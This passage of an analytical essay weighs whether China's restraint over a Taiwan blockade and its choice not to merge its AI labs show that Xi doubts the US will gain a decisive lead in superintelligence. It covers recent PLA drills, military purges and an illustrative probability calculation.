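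China's exercises have improved its ability to surround Taiwan. In the last days of December 2025, its forces practised air strikes and fired live ammunition around the island, which the PLA called a stern warning to separatists. Washington had just announced $11.1 billion in arms sales to Taiwan, the largest ever. Axios thinks China had probably planned the drills before that, but the sale clearly infuriated Beijing.

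Xi has also removed many of the officers who would have to run a war. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that controls the PLA, who had earlier led the command facing Taiwan. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general. New commanders need time to learn their jobs, which is a reason to expect delay. But they have seen what happens to generals who lose Xi's trust, and may tell him the army is ready when it isn't.

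AI is almost absent from the reasons officials give for any of this. The intelligence finding concerns plans and dates. The PLA tied its December drills to Taiwanese separatism. In May, Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in relations with the United States and warned of conflict if Washington mishandled it. In November, he raised AI and Taiwan as separate subjects. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick treat AI as a possible motive, but even they call it debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is imminent.

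### Disbelief or deterrence

China has not blockaded Taiwan or merged its AI labs. Its leaders may not expect a decisive American lead, or they may expect one and think both moves would make things worse. Outsiders can hardly tell which is true, because very few people know what Xi says in private, officials have strong reasons to repeat his phrases, and a government planning a surprise attack would try to sound calm.

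The absence of a blockade is only weak evidence about whether Xi believes in a decisive American lead. As a rough calculation, suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that he does. A blockade is so dangerous that Xi would probably hold back in any given year even if he believed in such a lead. The chance of his holding back might be perhaps 90 per cent if he believed in it and 99 per cent if he did not. After a year without a blockade, the observer should lower the 30 per cent only to about 28.

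A merger would be a better test because it is much safer. If a believer had a 50 per cent chance of ordering one and a sceptic a 5 per cent chance, the absence of a merger should lower the same 30 per cent to about 18. These numbers are made up, and a believer might reasonably prefer a milder form of pooling. But the continued competition between ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek is stronger evidence of what Xi believes than the absence of a move on Taiwan.

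The reason for China's restraint matters because disbelief in superintelligence could disappear much faster than the other reasons to avoid war. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders' doubts about superintelligence may make preventive war less likely for now. An American company could end those doubts within a day by publishing a convincing result. China would still export about a fifth of what it produces, its generals would still be new to their posts, and Taiwan would be just as hard to invade.
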